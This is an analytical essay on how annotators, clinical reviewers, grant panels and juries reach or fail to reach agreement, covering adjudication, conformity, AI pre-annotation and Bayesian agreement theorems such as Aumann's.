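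These figures depend on the judgment of one haematologist, who had also drafted the questions and trained the oncologists. Nobody independently checked the rulings. When Moll and colleagues later compared an AI system's answers with the reference answers, the haematologist decided that the reference was wrong and the system right in 11 cases, some of which may have been answers on which both oncologists had agreed. In another 39 cases, the haematologist found both answers defensible. That is far more than the 10 ambiguous cases in the table, although the AI system may have given defensible answers that neither oncologist had considered.

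Adjudicators can disagree with each other. In *Beyond Majority Vote* (Cecil and Freedman, 2026), adjudicators decided whether passages from chatbot answers to medical questions contained a factual error, after an annotator or a language model had suspected one. Two medical experts reviewed the same 114 passages and disagreed on 22 of them (19%). Two fact-checkers, who had to look up published evidence, disagreed on 66 of 203 (33%). The medical experts' agreement was barely better than chance (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.05), because they found errors in nearly every passage and seldom agreed on the exceptions. Most of the study's data had only one adjudicator per passage, so it can't show how often adjudicators would have disagreed.

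Some projects have annotators discuss their disagreements, then average the scores that still differ. In *Analyzing LLM Reasoning to Uncover Mental Health Stigma* (2026), two clinicians rated the severity of stigma in passages of text and discussed those on which their scores differed by more than one point. They agreed on a score for most of these, and the researchers averaged the two scores for the few that remained. If one clinician still gave a passage 2 and the other gave it 4, the dataset would record a 3, a score neither had given.

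### Two reviewers who settled everything

In *ROBOTO2* (Chintalapati, Lai and colleagues, 2025), two reviewers assessed how far flaws in 20 clinical trials might have biased the results. For each trial they answered 22 questions from a standard tool, such as whether patients knew which treatment they were receiving. Their kappa was initially only 0.40, even with "yes" and "probably yes" counted as the same answer. They then met once, went back to the official guidance, and agreed on every question.

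That must have covered a lot of disputes. Chintalapati and colleagues don't give the number, but a kappa of 0.40 means that the reviewers disagreed on 60% as many questions as they would have by chance. If chance agreement was between 30% and 60%, they disagreed on roughly 105 to 185 of the 440 questions. Many of these disagreements were probably linked, since the answer to one question can determine whether a reviewer has to answer the next.

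The disagreement was also systematic. One reviewer tended to see "some concerns" or "high risk" where the other was satisfied with what the trial had reported. This difference in strictness disappeared in discussion. The official guidance may have shown which reviewer was applying the tool correctly. Or one reviewer may have adopted the other's threshold to get through the meeting, since they agreed on joint answers and didn't record their final opinions privately. Having them assess 20 new trials separately would have been a good check. If the stricter reviewer had still been stricter, the meeting would have settled the answers but not the difference in strictness.

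### Psychiatrists who rate chatbots

Psychiatrists judging whether a chatbot has responded well to someone in distress have much less to go on than Chintalapati and colleagues' reviewers, who had detailed guidance to consult. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot responses to invented messages about problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis and addiction. They scored each response from 1 to 5 on eight factors, including empathy, correctness and the severity of potential harm. Beforehand, they spent 90 minutes together reviewing the scales and discussing practice examples.

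They still agreed poorly. The ICC ranged from 0.087 for "boundaries and ethical disclaimers" to 0.295 for "active listening". A common rule of thumb treats anything below 0.40 as poor.

An ICC can be low because raters differ a lot or because the things they rate differ little, and both seem to be true here. On severity of harm, where 5 means no foreseeable harm, the psychiatrists' average scores were 4.32, 3.94 and 4.73. Most of the responses were evidently fairly safe, which left few real differences to detect. Jafari and colleagues also report how far scores deviated from each other on average, which ranged from 0.46 to 0.60 points across the kinds of risk. If they measured deviation from the three raters' mean, as is usual, scores of 4, 4 and 5 would give 0.44 and scores of 3, 4 and 5 would give 0.67. So the typical disagreement was about one point on a five-point scale.

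The psychiatrists disagreed most about some of the most dangerous situations. Jafari and colleagues stress that disagreement was greatest on suicide and self-harm, where deviations averaged 0.598 and 0.566, although their table lists a slightly higher figure, 0.602, for responses that might reinforce hallucinations. Disagreement was lowest for responses about ADHD, at 0.461.

Much of the disagreement came from some raters tending to score higher than others. Rater A scored higher than Rater C in 52% of comparisons and lower in only 15%. The gap was widest on boundaries, where A averaged 3.82 and C averaged 2.13. C gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2.

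Krippendorff's alpha for that factor was −0.203, which Jafari and colleagues describe as systematic disagreement worse than chance, in which the other raters scored low when one scored high. But a constant difference in strictness is enough to make alpha negative, even if the raters did not rank the responses in opposite orders, as this description suggests they did. For example, if A and B gave every response a 4 and C gave every response a 2, alpha would be about −0.5, even though no rater ranked any response above another.

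### Three clinical outlooks

After the ratings, Jafari and colleagues interviewed each psychiatrist for up to an hour. Psychiatrist A put safety first and was broadly satisfied with a response that wouldn't hurt anyone. B cared most about whether the person would seek help, and saw a safe but cold response as a failure. C emphasised cultural context and wanted chatbots to be explicit about their limits. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists disagreed because they held coherent but incompatible clinical outlooks, not because they had made errors.

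The interviews make this plausible, but the researchers conducted them after the ratings, to explain patterns they had already found. Only one psychiatrist held each outlook, so the effect of an outlook can't be separated from that person's habit of scoring high or low. No psychiatrist rated the same response twice, so nobody knows how much of the disagreement arose because a psychiatrist's own ratings varied from one occasion to another.

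C's scores also fit the account less well than Jafari and colleagues suggest. On their published harm scales, high scores mean less harm, so C's high scores would make C the most lenient of the three about harm. Jafari and colleagues instead read these scores as a sign that C saw more danger in the responses, in keeping with C's strictness elsewhere. C probably did not use the scale backwards, because an average of 4.73 would then mean that nearly every response risked death or irreversible injury.

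### Whether adjudication would have helped

Jafari and colleagues doubt that adjudication could have resolved these disagreements, partly because the psychiatrists had already had a calibration session. But the psychiatrists used that session to practise on other examples, and they never discussed the responses on which they later disagreed. Jafari and colleagues also worry that longer discussion would produce conformity instead of independent judgment. This worry is reasonable, given that one technologist's labels disappeared from the sleep panel's decisions, but researchers can guard against conformity by collecting final ratings in private.

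They also argue that adjudication would require a psychiatrist to abandon a clinical philosophy. Their main example, the dispute over boundaries, doesn't clearly support this. C said that a response earned a high score only if it explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI, not a professional. A thought it was enough for the response to suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy. The written scale reserved a 4 for responses with a "clear role statement" and a 2 for those that had no disclaimer and overstepped into diagnosis or treatment. It had no obvious place for a response that lacked a disclaimer but didn't overstep. One more sentence in the instructions could have settled how to score such responses, and A could have followed it without believing that disclaimers matter.

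Jafari and colleagues could reply, perhaps rightly, that this only moves the disagreement to what the instructions should require. But nobody asked A and C whether they would still disagree about that after hearing each other's reasons.

Their remaining argument is that adjudication requires a correct answer for discussion to reveal, and this field may not have one. As B put it, "There's no blood test for a good response." But the lack of a test doesn't show that there is no correct answer. Sleep technologists have no independent test of the true sleep stage either, and they still resolved most of their disputes. Adjudication also doesn't require a correct answer. If the psychiatrists had reviewed each other's reasons and kept their scores, that would have been much better evidence for Jafari and colleagues' view.

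Jafari and colleagues describe part of the disagreement as irreducible, meaning roughly that no further discussion or information would remove it. They didn't run an adjudication, so they inferred this from three people's ratings and interviews rather than measuring it. They accept that other panels need to replicate their results, and that further calibration might address some of the differences in outlook.

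Missing information could also explain some of the disagreement. The psychiatrists saw one message and one response, with no history or follow-up. B said that raters have to imagine who is receiving the response, and may imagine different people. Two psychiatrists with the same outlook could easily disagree for that reason.

Clinicians can agree much better about chatbots and suicide under other conditions. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations, with three rating each one. They saw up to 20 turns instead of a single reply, and received feedback on their agreement after every 30 conversations. Most items on the scoring form covered specific behaviour, such as whether the chatbot had asked a clear, direct question about suicidal thoughts. All three clinicians gave the same rating in 336 of 450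 cases (75%), and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.77.

The comparison is imperfect. The six clinicians all worked for Spring Health, the company that employed most of the researchers behind the test, and may have shared habits from their work. Conversations that posed no risk also automatically received "not relevant" on four of the five scales, which inflates agreement somewhat. But the form had a rule on the point that divided A and C. Under that rule, a chatbot that never reminds the user that it is an AI can't receive the top rating for boundaries. A clinician who shared A's view would have had to mark such a chatbot down, whether or not she thought the reminder would help anyone.

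## Whether one panel's agreement carries over to other panels and rater groups

The online panels of sleep technologists settled 63% of their disputes, but each panel scored a different patient. A second panel scoring the same night might have settled just as many disputes but chosen different sleep stages. Agreement within a panel is much better evidence about an item if other panels, working separately, reach the same answer.

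### How a panel can agree without learning anything

A rater may change her label without learning anything about the item. She may give in because her colleagues outnumber her, because one of them sounds very sure, or because she is tired and wants the session to end. She may also earn money by agreeing, as the crowdworkers in the 2018 sarcasm experiment did.

Juries can also agree without the evidence having convinced every juror. *A Jury of One*, in which Waters and Hans used data from nearly 3,500 jurors to study conformity and dissent, reports that about 6% of criminal juries hang. Some of the other 94% presumably had a dissenter who gave way, and a verdict doesn't show whether her colleagues persuaded her or wore her down.

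An annotation procedure can also favour the majority. In *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias* (Bell, Coria Meglioli and colleagues, 2024), one panel of three researchers labelled English audio clips for toxicity and another labelled Spanish ones. They covered 1,954 clips and were unanimous at first on 66% of them. By the end, they had failed to reach consensus on only eight, or about 1% of the roughly 660 clips they had initially disputed. (On another 40, they agreed that nobody could tell.)

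But the panels discussed only 7% of the clips. The majority's label became final unless someone objected, so more than 500 disputes ended when the outvoted annotator saw that label and didn't object. She may have realised she had made a mistake, or she may have thought the clip wasn't worth a meeting.

Deference to a senior colleague is harder to rule out in *Group discussions improve reliability and validity of rated categories* (Beher, Treml and Wintle, 2025). Five people classified 21 papers on conservation management by 23 variables, such as the type of threat to wildlife, and discussion resolved most of their differences. But many of the changes were probably real corrections, because the most common cause of disagreement was mistakes, such as overlooking something in the text. The researchers also kept reminding the raters that they didn't have to agree.

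However, one of the five was the lead researcher, who had already classified the papers and ran the discussions. The other four were students. Beher and colleagues measured reliability as the students' average agreement with the lead researcher, which would rise if the students deferred to her or him. They measured validity by how rarely a rater changed her answers after discussion, so a stubborn rater would seem more accurate than one who listened.

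### The arithmetic of independent panels

Suppose 60% of raters would call a certain comment toxic and 40% would call it acceptable. Researchers recruit panels of three at random, and each panel adopts whichever label most of its members favoured at the start. The share of panels that choose "toxic" is

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648

About 72% of panels begin with a dispute and all of them end unanimous, so the survival rate is zero. But the probability that two panels choose different labels is

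2 × 0.648 × 0.352 = 0.456

or about 46%. Two individuals who have never discussed the comment differ 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), so the panels are hardly more consistent with each other than individuals are.

The result depends on how panels settle their disputes:

| How each panel settles | Panels choosing "toxic" | Two panels differ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone follows one member, picked at random | 60% | 48% |
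| Everyone follows the initial majority | 65% | 46% |
| Everyone chooses "toxic" if any member favoured it | 94% | 12% |

The last row could describe a comment whose hidden insult is obvious once someone points it out. In the word puzzles in *Cicero*, a player who heard the missing meaning could likewise check it herself. Every panel ends unanimous under all three rules, so only a comparison between panels can distinguish the rules.

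Agreement between panels doesn't prove that they are right. Panels that call a comment toxic whenever anyone objects, to be safe, would also produce the last row. Large panels also agree with one another if they only follow their own majority, because few of them recruit an unusual majority. With 101 members each, two such panels would differ only about 4% of the time. They would reliably report what most raters think, which could be wrong.

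Few annotation projects give the same items to several panels. The 2018 sarcasm experiment is a partial exception. Its 308 groups worked on 80 items, an average of nearly four groups per item, so data like these could show whether separate groups settled on the same label.

### Hospital records

*A large scale randomized controlled trial on herding in peer-review discussions* (Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues, 2023) cites four earlier studies in which discussion increased agreement among reviewers within a group. In those studies, agreement between groups that discussed the same submission separately did not improve, and often fell.

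One of the four, published in 2000, was about the quality of hospital care. Thirteen physicians carried out 741 reviews of the records of 95 patients who had suffered serious complications, such as kidney failure. They judged alone how far medical care had caused the complication and how good the care had been. Then they met in pairs, discussed their differences, cleared up factual discrepancies and rated the record again. Reliability, where 1 would mean perfect agreement, changed as follows:

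| | Before discussion | After discussion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cause of complication, same pair | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| Cause of complication, different pairs | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Quality of care, same pair | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| Quality of care, different pairs | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Discussion hardly raised agreement between physicians in different pairs, as it should have if it had mainly uncovered what the records showed. The researchers called the improvement within pairs illusory.

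Simple compromise would produce almost exactly these figures. Let w be the correlation between partners' ratings before discussion, and b the correlation between physicians from different pairs. Suppose that partners learn nothing about the record but each move the same share of the way towards the midpoint of their two ratings, until their correlation reaches w′. The midpoints stay where they were, so the covariance between different pairs doesn't change. But the ratings become less spread out, with their variance falling to (1 + w)/(1 + w′) of its original value. The correlation between different pairs therefore becomes

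b′ = b × (1 + w′) / (1 + w)

For the cause of the complication, this gives 0.42 (0.36 × 1.71/1.46), compared with an actual figure of 0.40. For quality of care, it gives 0.16 (0.14 × 1.58/1.35), compared with 0.17. Physicians meeting halfway between their two ratings is enough to explain the small improvement in agreement between pairs. With only 13 physicians, the match may be partly luck, and new mistakes could have cancelled out some real corrections.

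Even before discussing a record, partners also agreed with each other more than physicians from different pairs did, especially on quality of care (0.35 versus 0.14). They had apparently developed shared habits by working together, but these habits did not improve their agreement with physicians outside the pair.

### Grant panels

After discussion, reviewers of grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) agreed within their own panels but not across panels. Four panels of experienced reviewers, set up for research, discussed and scored the same pool of applications. Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.08 among individual reviewers before discussion. Afterwards, alpha was 0.67 within panels and −0.05 between them.

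Compromise alone should have made panels agree with each other somewhat more than individuals do, because a panel's score combines several opinions and individual quirks should partly cancel out. The estimate is rough because there were only four panels, and the drop from 0.08 to −0.05 could easily be noise. But the figures provide no evidence that the panels were converging on the merits of the applications.

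Part of the reason may be that a few people influence everyone else's scores. *Laughter and the Chair* (Pier, Raclaw and colleagues, 2019) explains that usually three scientists review an NIH application in detail and announce their scores to the panel. The other panellists then anchor their scores to these. The panel's average therefore reflects fewer independent opinions than the panel has members.

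Panels may also develop their own conventions. Pier and colleagues describe "score calibration talk", in which panellists discuss the scores themselves. For example, a panellist might tell a reviewer that her comments are harsher than her score. If one panel decides that a minor flaw deserves a 2 and another decides it deserves a 4, their scores will differ even if they agree about every flaw. This lowers alpha, as it did for the psychiatrists' scores on boundaries. Some of the disagreement between panels may therefore have come from how they used the scale rather than how they judged the applications.

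### Whether the first speaker decides

Whoever speaks first may also set the direction of a discussion. Stelmakh and colleagues tested this at ICML 2020, a large machine learning conference whose reviewers discuss papers online without seeing each other's names. They selected 1,544 borderline papers with some disagreement between reviewers. They asked the most favourable reviewer to open the discussion for a random half of the papers, and the most critical reviewer to open it for the rest.

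Many reviewers followed their instructions. The most favourable reviewer opened 53% of discussions in the first half and 9% in the second. The conference accepted 21% of papers in the first half and 25% in the second. This difference was not significant (p = 0.10), and if reviewers followed the first speaker, one would expect the first half to have the higher acceptance rate.

Reviewers moved closer together. Those who opened the discussion shifted towards the average of the initial scores, other reviewers' changes offset theirs, and the overall mean moved by only 0.01 on a six-point scale. This looks much like the compromise between physicians, with no advantage to speaking first.

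The result may not apply to the NIH panels, where people know who is talking and hear the scores aloud. It also leaves open whether reviewers followed the majority. Since each paper had only one discussion, the trial can't show how often a second group would have reached a different decision.

### Juries that repeat themselves

Hu, Whiting and Bernstein (2021), in *Can Online Juries Make Consistent, Repeatable Decisions?*, tested whether the same jury would judge similar cases the same way. Jurors deliberated online, then met again for a similar case under new pseudonyms, so that they didn't realise they had worked together before. The juries were as consistent as individuals.

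The legal website JD Supra reports that 1,403 people took part. Juries matched their earlier decision about 63% of the time, compared with 46% for groups whose individual votes the researchers combined without discussion.

This is evidence that deliberation makes a group's decisions more stable, but a stable jury may still disagree with other juries. If every juror had a fixed opinion and every jury followed its majority, each jury would repeat its verdict every time, but two juries would still differ as often as the three-person panels in the example above. Hu and colleagues found that the consistency they observed came partly from a similar process, in which the initial majority's opinion hardened into consensus. To learn how much a verdict depends on who is on the jury, researchers would have to give the same case to separate juries.

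### Agreement from a shared suggestion

Annotators who never communicate can still influence one another's agreement indirectly if they all see the same suggestion. The shared explanations in *ReasonScaffold* raised this problem. AI pre-annotation, in which a model proposes labels for people to correct, raises it more directly because annotators see the proposed answer.

In *An Evaluation of Hybrid Annotation Workflows on High-Ambiguity Spatiotemporal Video Footage* (Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and colleagues, 2025), 18 volunteers divided videos into segments and marked each segment as normal or abnormal, where abnormal meant a crime, accident or catastrophe. Each volunteer annotated five videos from scratch and five with segments that a model had suggested. For each of the 30 videos, three volunteers had the suggestions and three others did not.

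Annotators agreed slightly more when they had the model's suggestions (0.67) than when they did not (0.62), on a measure where 1 means identical segments and 0 means chance. Gutiérrez and colleagues also compared each person's work with the consensus of all six annotators to check whether the model had distorted people's judgment. People with suggestions matched the consensus about as well as people without (0.64 against 0.63), and the researchers concluded there was no distortion.

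But half the annotators behind each consensus had seen the model's suggestions. If the suggestions had biased those three in the same direction, they would have biased the consensus too. A consensus of the three unassisted annotators would have been a much better standard.

Another result is tentative evidence that the suggestions did have some influence. Gutiérrez and colleagues used CLIP, an image model from the same family as the one behind the suggestions, to measure how neatly the segments separated. The average score rose from 0.28 without suggestions to 0.41 with them. They interpret this as a reduction in random variation between annotators, and they acknowledge that using a related model introduces bias. Segments copied from a model would score well when measured with a similar model, whether or not they captured the events better. Some volunteers did report suggestions so good that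 they only had to review and submit them.

A better test would compare annotators who had seen suggestions from different models. *ReasonScaffold* would likewise have been a better test if it had compared people who had read rival explanations.

### Whether the same items stay disputed

Panels may also differ in which items they initially dispute. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025), 33 annotators on a graduate course judged chatbot replies in 720 conversations, each with two possible replies. Each conversation had two annotators, who rated each reply from 1 to 5 and, on another occasion, chose the better reply and marked how much better it was.

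Dsouza and Kovatchev called an item ambiguous if the two annotators' scores differed by at least three points. About 10% of the single ratings and 13% of the comparisons were ambiguous, but the two sets overlapped by only 25%. They concluded that disagreement depends more on the design of the task than on the item.

The overlap is low but not negligible, since two unrelated sets of these sizes would overlap by only about 11% to 15%, depending on how the two ratings in a conversation are matched to the single comparison. Some items therefore seem to be harder than others under both formats.

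Annotators' ordinary inconsistency could also explain much of the difference. They expressed the same preference in both formats only 60% of the time, barely more often than two different annotators matched each other within one format (54% for ratings, 59% for comparisons). In Abercrombie and colleagues' study, people who relabelled items two weeks later were also not much more consistent with themselves than with others. To separate the effect of the format from this inconsistency, some annotators would have to do the same task twice.

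The overlap was even smaller, below 7%, between the items that divided people and those that divided pairs of language models. But these models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and their reasons for disagreeing may have little to do with why people disagree. So the result is poor evidence about whether two groups of people would dispute the same items.

### Groups with different majorities

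Panels from different social or political groups can each reach agreement and still end up further apart than their members were at the start. Suppose 70% of group A and 40% of group B would call a comment toxic. If each group forms its own panels of three and every panel unanimously adopts its initial majority's view, 78% of A's panels will call the comment toxic (0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3), but only 35% of B's will. The gap between the groups will have grown from 30 percentage points to 43.

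This doesn't always happen. If the initial shares were 90% and 70%, the gap would shrink slightly, from 20 points to 19, because both groups lean the same way and A's share is already close to 100%.

Mixed panels can instead hide a gap between groups. A panel with two members from group A and one from group B would call the comment toxic about 66% of the time. Its members would all leave with the panel's label, so the groups would appear to agree. Asking them to rate new comments privately would better test whether they had come to share a standard.

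The initial gaps seem fairly small in at least one dataset about AI. For *PLURIHARMS*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate 150 requests to AI systems from 0 (benign) to 100 (as harmful as possible). They deliberately chose many borderline requests, such as a question about which objects academic literature most often mentions in cases of self-harm.

People who had experienced more toxicity online or used social media more often gave higher ratings, while participants who were male, liberal or more educated gave lower ones. Demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3% of the variance in ratings, or 6.9% when the model also included combinations of traits. A difference of about 0.3 standard deviations between the average ratings of two equally large groups would account for 2.3% of the variance, and a difference of about 0.5 would account for 6.9%.

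Li and colleagues note that these percentages understate how much traits contribute to disagreement, since much of the total variance comes from some requests being more harmful than others. They also found that some differences depended on the request. Political affiliation, for example, was associated with how much weight people gave to harm to children.

The evidence that particular traits matter is less secure than it looks, though. The trait model accounted for differences between requests, but not for how strict each person generally was beyond what their traits predicted. It therefore treated 150 ratings from one strict person almost like ratings from 150 different people. With only 100 participants, a few unusual ones could make a trait seem important.

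Li and colleagues neither had participants discuss their ratings nor gave them more information, so their results can't show whether doing so would shrink the gaps between social groups. Few annotation studies measure this. Schaekermann and colleagues, Weber-Genzel and colleagues, and Chen and Zhang mostly tracked disagreement between individual raters instead.

Overall agreement can stay the same while the gap between rater groups widens, so the gap has to be measured separately. Suppose groups A and B are equally large, and after an intervention the share who call a comment toxic rises from 70% to 80% in A and falls from 40% to 30% in B. The share among all raters is still 55%, so two raters picked at random disagree as often as before (49.5% of the time), but the gap between the groups has grown from 30 points to 50.

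## What theory predicts when people share everything they know

Annotators didn't share everything they knew in any of the experiments so far, and some of the disputes that remained might have ended if they had shared more. Economists and game theorists have worked out what should happen when people reason perfectly and hold nothing back. Real annotators fall well short of this ideal, but the theory helps show what agreement depends on.

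### Priors, evidence and updating

The theory treats beliefs as probabilities. A person's prior is the probability she gives a claim before she sees some evidence, and her posterior is the probability she gives it afterwards. Bayesian updating is the standard rule for getting from one to the other, and it is simplest in terms of odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × strength of the evidence

The strength of a piece of evidence is how many times more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false.

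Suppose Ana and Ben are judging whether a review is sarcastic, and both start at even odds, or 50%. Ana notices some oddly precise praise, which is three times as common in sarcastic reviews as in sincere ones. Her odds become 3 to 1, or 75%. Ben notices that the customer bought the product again, which is twice as common in sincere reviews. His odds become 1 to 2, or 33%. If they tell each other what they noticed, both can do the same sum:

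1 × 3 × 1/2 = 3/2

Both end at odds of 3 to 2, or 60%.

The sum is right only if the cues are independent, meaning that within sarcastic reviews, and within sincere ones, each cue is equally common with or without the other. If Ana and Ben had noticed the same precise praise, both would be at 75% and should stay there. But if they exchanged only their percentages, they might count the praise twice and arrive at 90%.

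### Aumann's agreement theorem

Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal. They don't need to have the same evidence, or even know what each other's evidence is.

Common knowledge is a demanding condition. A fact is common knowledge between Ana and Ben if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that, and so on without end. Aumann thought two people could reach it by telling each other their posterior probabilities, if they trust each other. His proof also assumes that both update correctly and that each knows what kinds of information the other might have received.

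The proof starts by assuming it is common knowledge that Ana puts the probability of sarcasm at 75% and Ben puts it at 33%. Ana's private information narrows the possibilities left open by their common knowledge to one of several groups that don't overlap. Her posterior must be 75% in every group, since otherwise it wouldn't be common knowledge that she is at 75%. The average over all the groups is therefore also 75%. But the same reasoning about Ben gives 33% for the same set of possibilities. Under a single shared prior, that set can have only one probability of sarcasm, so Ana's and Ben's posteriors can't differ if both are common knowledge.

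Two people can know each other's posteriors and still disagree. Aumann's example has four equally likely possibilities, which could be four people who might have written a review. Authors 1 and 4 are always sarcastic, and authors 2 and 3 are always sincere. Ana can tell only whether the author is in the pair 1 and 2 or the pair 3 and 4. Ben can recognise author 4 but can't tell the others apart. The review was in fact written by author 1.

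Ana therefore says 50%, and Ben, who knows only that it wasn't author 4, says 33%. Each could have predicted the other's figure, because Ana knows that Ben hasn't recognised author 4, and Ben knows that Ana would be at 50% with either pair. But Ben can't rule out author 3, and if author 3 had written the review, Ana wouldn't know whether Ben had recognised author 4. Ben's figure is therefore not common knowledge, so the two figures can differ.

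Talking changes this. When Ben says 33%, he makes it common knowledge that author 4 didn't write the review. If author 3 had written it, Ana could now work that out and would drop to 0%. Instead she says 50% again, so Ben rules out author 3 and moves to 50% too.

### Reaching agreement by exchanging opinions

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982) proved in *We Can't Disagree Forever* that two people who share a prior and have finitely many possible pieces of information will agree after finitely many steps just by announcing their posteriors back and forth and updating each time. But for any number of steps, there is an example in which both people repeat the same conflicting posteriors until the last step, when they agree.

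In *Rational Dialogues* (2023), the same two economists proved that almost any finite exchange of opinions could be the start of a rational conversation. The only exception is when somebody claims complete certainty and the other person doesn't immediately agree. So when researchers end a chat after two or three rounds, a deadlock doesn't prove that anyone reasoned badly. In practice, though, an annotator who keeps repeating herself is probably just sticking to her view.

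People can also agree without having used all their evidence. The following example is adapted from an abstract one in *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner, 2021). Suppose a review is sarcastic exactly when its star rating and its text point in opposite directions, and all four combinations of positive and negative are equally likely. Ana sees only the stars and Ben sees only the text. Both put the chance of sarcasm at 50%, so they agree from the start and learn nothing by exchanging percentages. If they had told each other what they saw, they would have known for certain whether the review was sarcastic.

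Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed that such cases are rare in theory. Different evidence nearly always leads to different posteriors, even if only slightly, so an exact posterior reveals the evidence behind it. If 51% of ratings were positive, for instance, Ben would say 49% after reading a positive text and 51% after reading a negative one, and Ana could work out which he had read. But few annotators could state their beliefs this precisely, and most projects ask them only for a label. The problem may therefore be fairly common in annotation, which is a good reason to have annotators exchange reasons as well as answers.

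Frongillo and colleagues proved that agreement leads people to the pooled answer when their information is "substitutable", which roughly means that each person's evidence is less useful to someone who already has the other's. The stars and the text are the opposite case, because neither is useful without the other.

Even the pooled answer can be wrong. *Agreeing to Disagree*, a survey by Bonanno and Nehring (1997), describes two scientists who start 75% confident in a false claim. They run different experiments, which move one to 86% and the other to 71%. They then exchange opinions until they agree on 78%, which is slightly further from the truth than where they began.

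All these results assume perfect common knowledge, which a real conversation may never produce. But Pawlowitsch, Schrott and Toneian (2026) proved in *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems* that if two people come close to common knowledge of their posteriors, those posteriors can differ only by a limited amount, which depends on how far short of common knowledge they fall.

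### The same evidence with different priors

Now suppose Ana and Ben notice the same cues as before but have different priors. Ana starts at 4 to 1 in favour of sarcasm, and Ben starts at 4 to 1 against. After they share both cues, their odds are:

Ana: 4 × 3 × 1/2 = 6, or 86%

Ben: 1/4 × 3 × 1/2 = 3/8, or 27%

Ana and Ben have shared both cues, trusted each other and updated correctly, and they still disagree. Aumann's theorem doesn't apply because it requires a common prior, which they never had. Any evidence they share multiplies both their odds by the same number, so Ana's odds will always be 16 times Ben's.

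Sharing can even widen their disagreement. If Ana had noticed the repeat purchase and Ben the precise praise, they would have been at 67% and 43% before they talked, a gap of 24 points. Afterwards they would still end up at 86% and 27%, a gap of 58.

But a prior has to come from somewhere, and Ana's and Ben's may differ because of evidence they haven't shared. Perhaps Ana has read 100 similar reviews, 80 of them sarcastic, and Ben has read another 100, 20 of them sarcastic. If they pooled this experience, they would have 100 sarcastic reviews out of 200, or even odds, and the two cues would then raise both their estimates to 60%. Few people could list the reviews that shaped their expectations, though, so researchers will often find it hard to tell a difference in priors from a difference in experience that annotators can't describe.

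### Whether enough evidence brings people together

Different priors should matter less as shared evidence builds up. Four independent cues, each 3 to 1 in favour of sarcasm, would take Ana from 80% to 99.7% and Ben from 20% to 95%. Blackwell and Dubins proved a general theorem of this kind in 1962. *Change My View?* (2026) explains that two Bayesians who see the same endless stream of evidence will come to make the same predictions about the future if neither had a dogmatic prior.

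People can make the same predictions and still disagree about what the evidence means. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016) showed in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* that a tiny amount of doubt about how to interpret evidence can keep people disagreeing forever.

In their simplest example, Ana and Ben want to know whether an extremely prolific reviewer is a satirist, so they count how many of the reviews contain exaggeration. Ana is almost sure that satirists exaggerate in 70% of their reviews and sincere reviewers in 30%. Ben is almost sure that the figures are 72% and 28%. Each allows a very small chance that exaggeration is unrelated to whether a reviewer is a satirist.

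After tens of thousands of reviews, the share with exaggeration settles at 70%, and Ana concludes that the reviewer is a satirist. Ben expected 72% or 28%, and with so many reviews he can't put the difference down to luck. He decides that exaggeration is no guide after all and returns to his prior. If Ana began at 33% and Ben at 67%, she is now almost certain that the reviewer is a satirist, and he is back at 67%. If the share had settled at 72%, Ben would be almost certain and Ana would be back at 33%. Wherever the share settles, they end up at least 33 points apart, even though both expect future reviews to contain exaggeration at the same rate.

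The result depends on how people's doubts are distributed. If they treat large surprises as extremely improbable, as under a normal distribution, a little doubt causes only a little disagreement. Acemoglu and colleagues proved that when the doubt is small enough, people's beliefs come close together for a long stretch before they separate. Annotators usually have only a handful of cues per item, so they will never reach the point at which Ana's and Ben's beliefs separate.

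The broader point does apply to annotation. Acemoglu and colleagues describe two economists reading a study that finds peer effects. The one who already believed such effects are small is more likely to call the study unreliable. Similarly, one annotator can take the umbrella review's five stars as a sign of sincerity while another takes them as part of the joke.

### Whether rational people must share priors

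Many economists assume that rational people have a common prior. Aumann calls this the Harsanyi doctrine, after the game theorist John Harsanyi, who argued that people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for assigning different probabilities. On this view, Ana and Ben's different priors must come from different information or from a mistake. Economists often add that long shared experience will have made people's beliefs converge, but the result of Acemoglu and colleagues weakens that argument.

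Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asked why economists let people have personal tastes but not personal probabilities. He also described perhaps the most obvious argument against common priors, which is that people who had them could never openly disagree, yet apparently rational people do so all the time.

Lederman replies in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* that an open disagreement between two experts doesn't show that their priors differ. Aumann's proof requires more than a shared prior and correct updating. It must also be common knowledge which prior people share and that everyone updates correctly. Lederman constructs cases in which two people share a prior and update correctly, but still disagree openly because one of these facts isn't common knowledge.

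*Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes* (Hanson, 2006) defends common priors by asking where priors come from. Suppose Ana learns that she is more suspicious than Ben only because of a gene she inherited. Her inheriting it has nothing to do with whether the review is sarcastic, so she has no reason to think her suspicion makes her more accurate. Hanson argues that she can keep her prior only if she believes that the process that produced it was better at producing accurate priors than the one that produced Ben's. She might have good grounds to believe this if she had spent years reading joke reviews, but then she and Ben would differ in the information they have.

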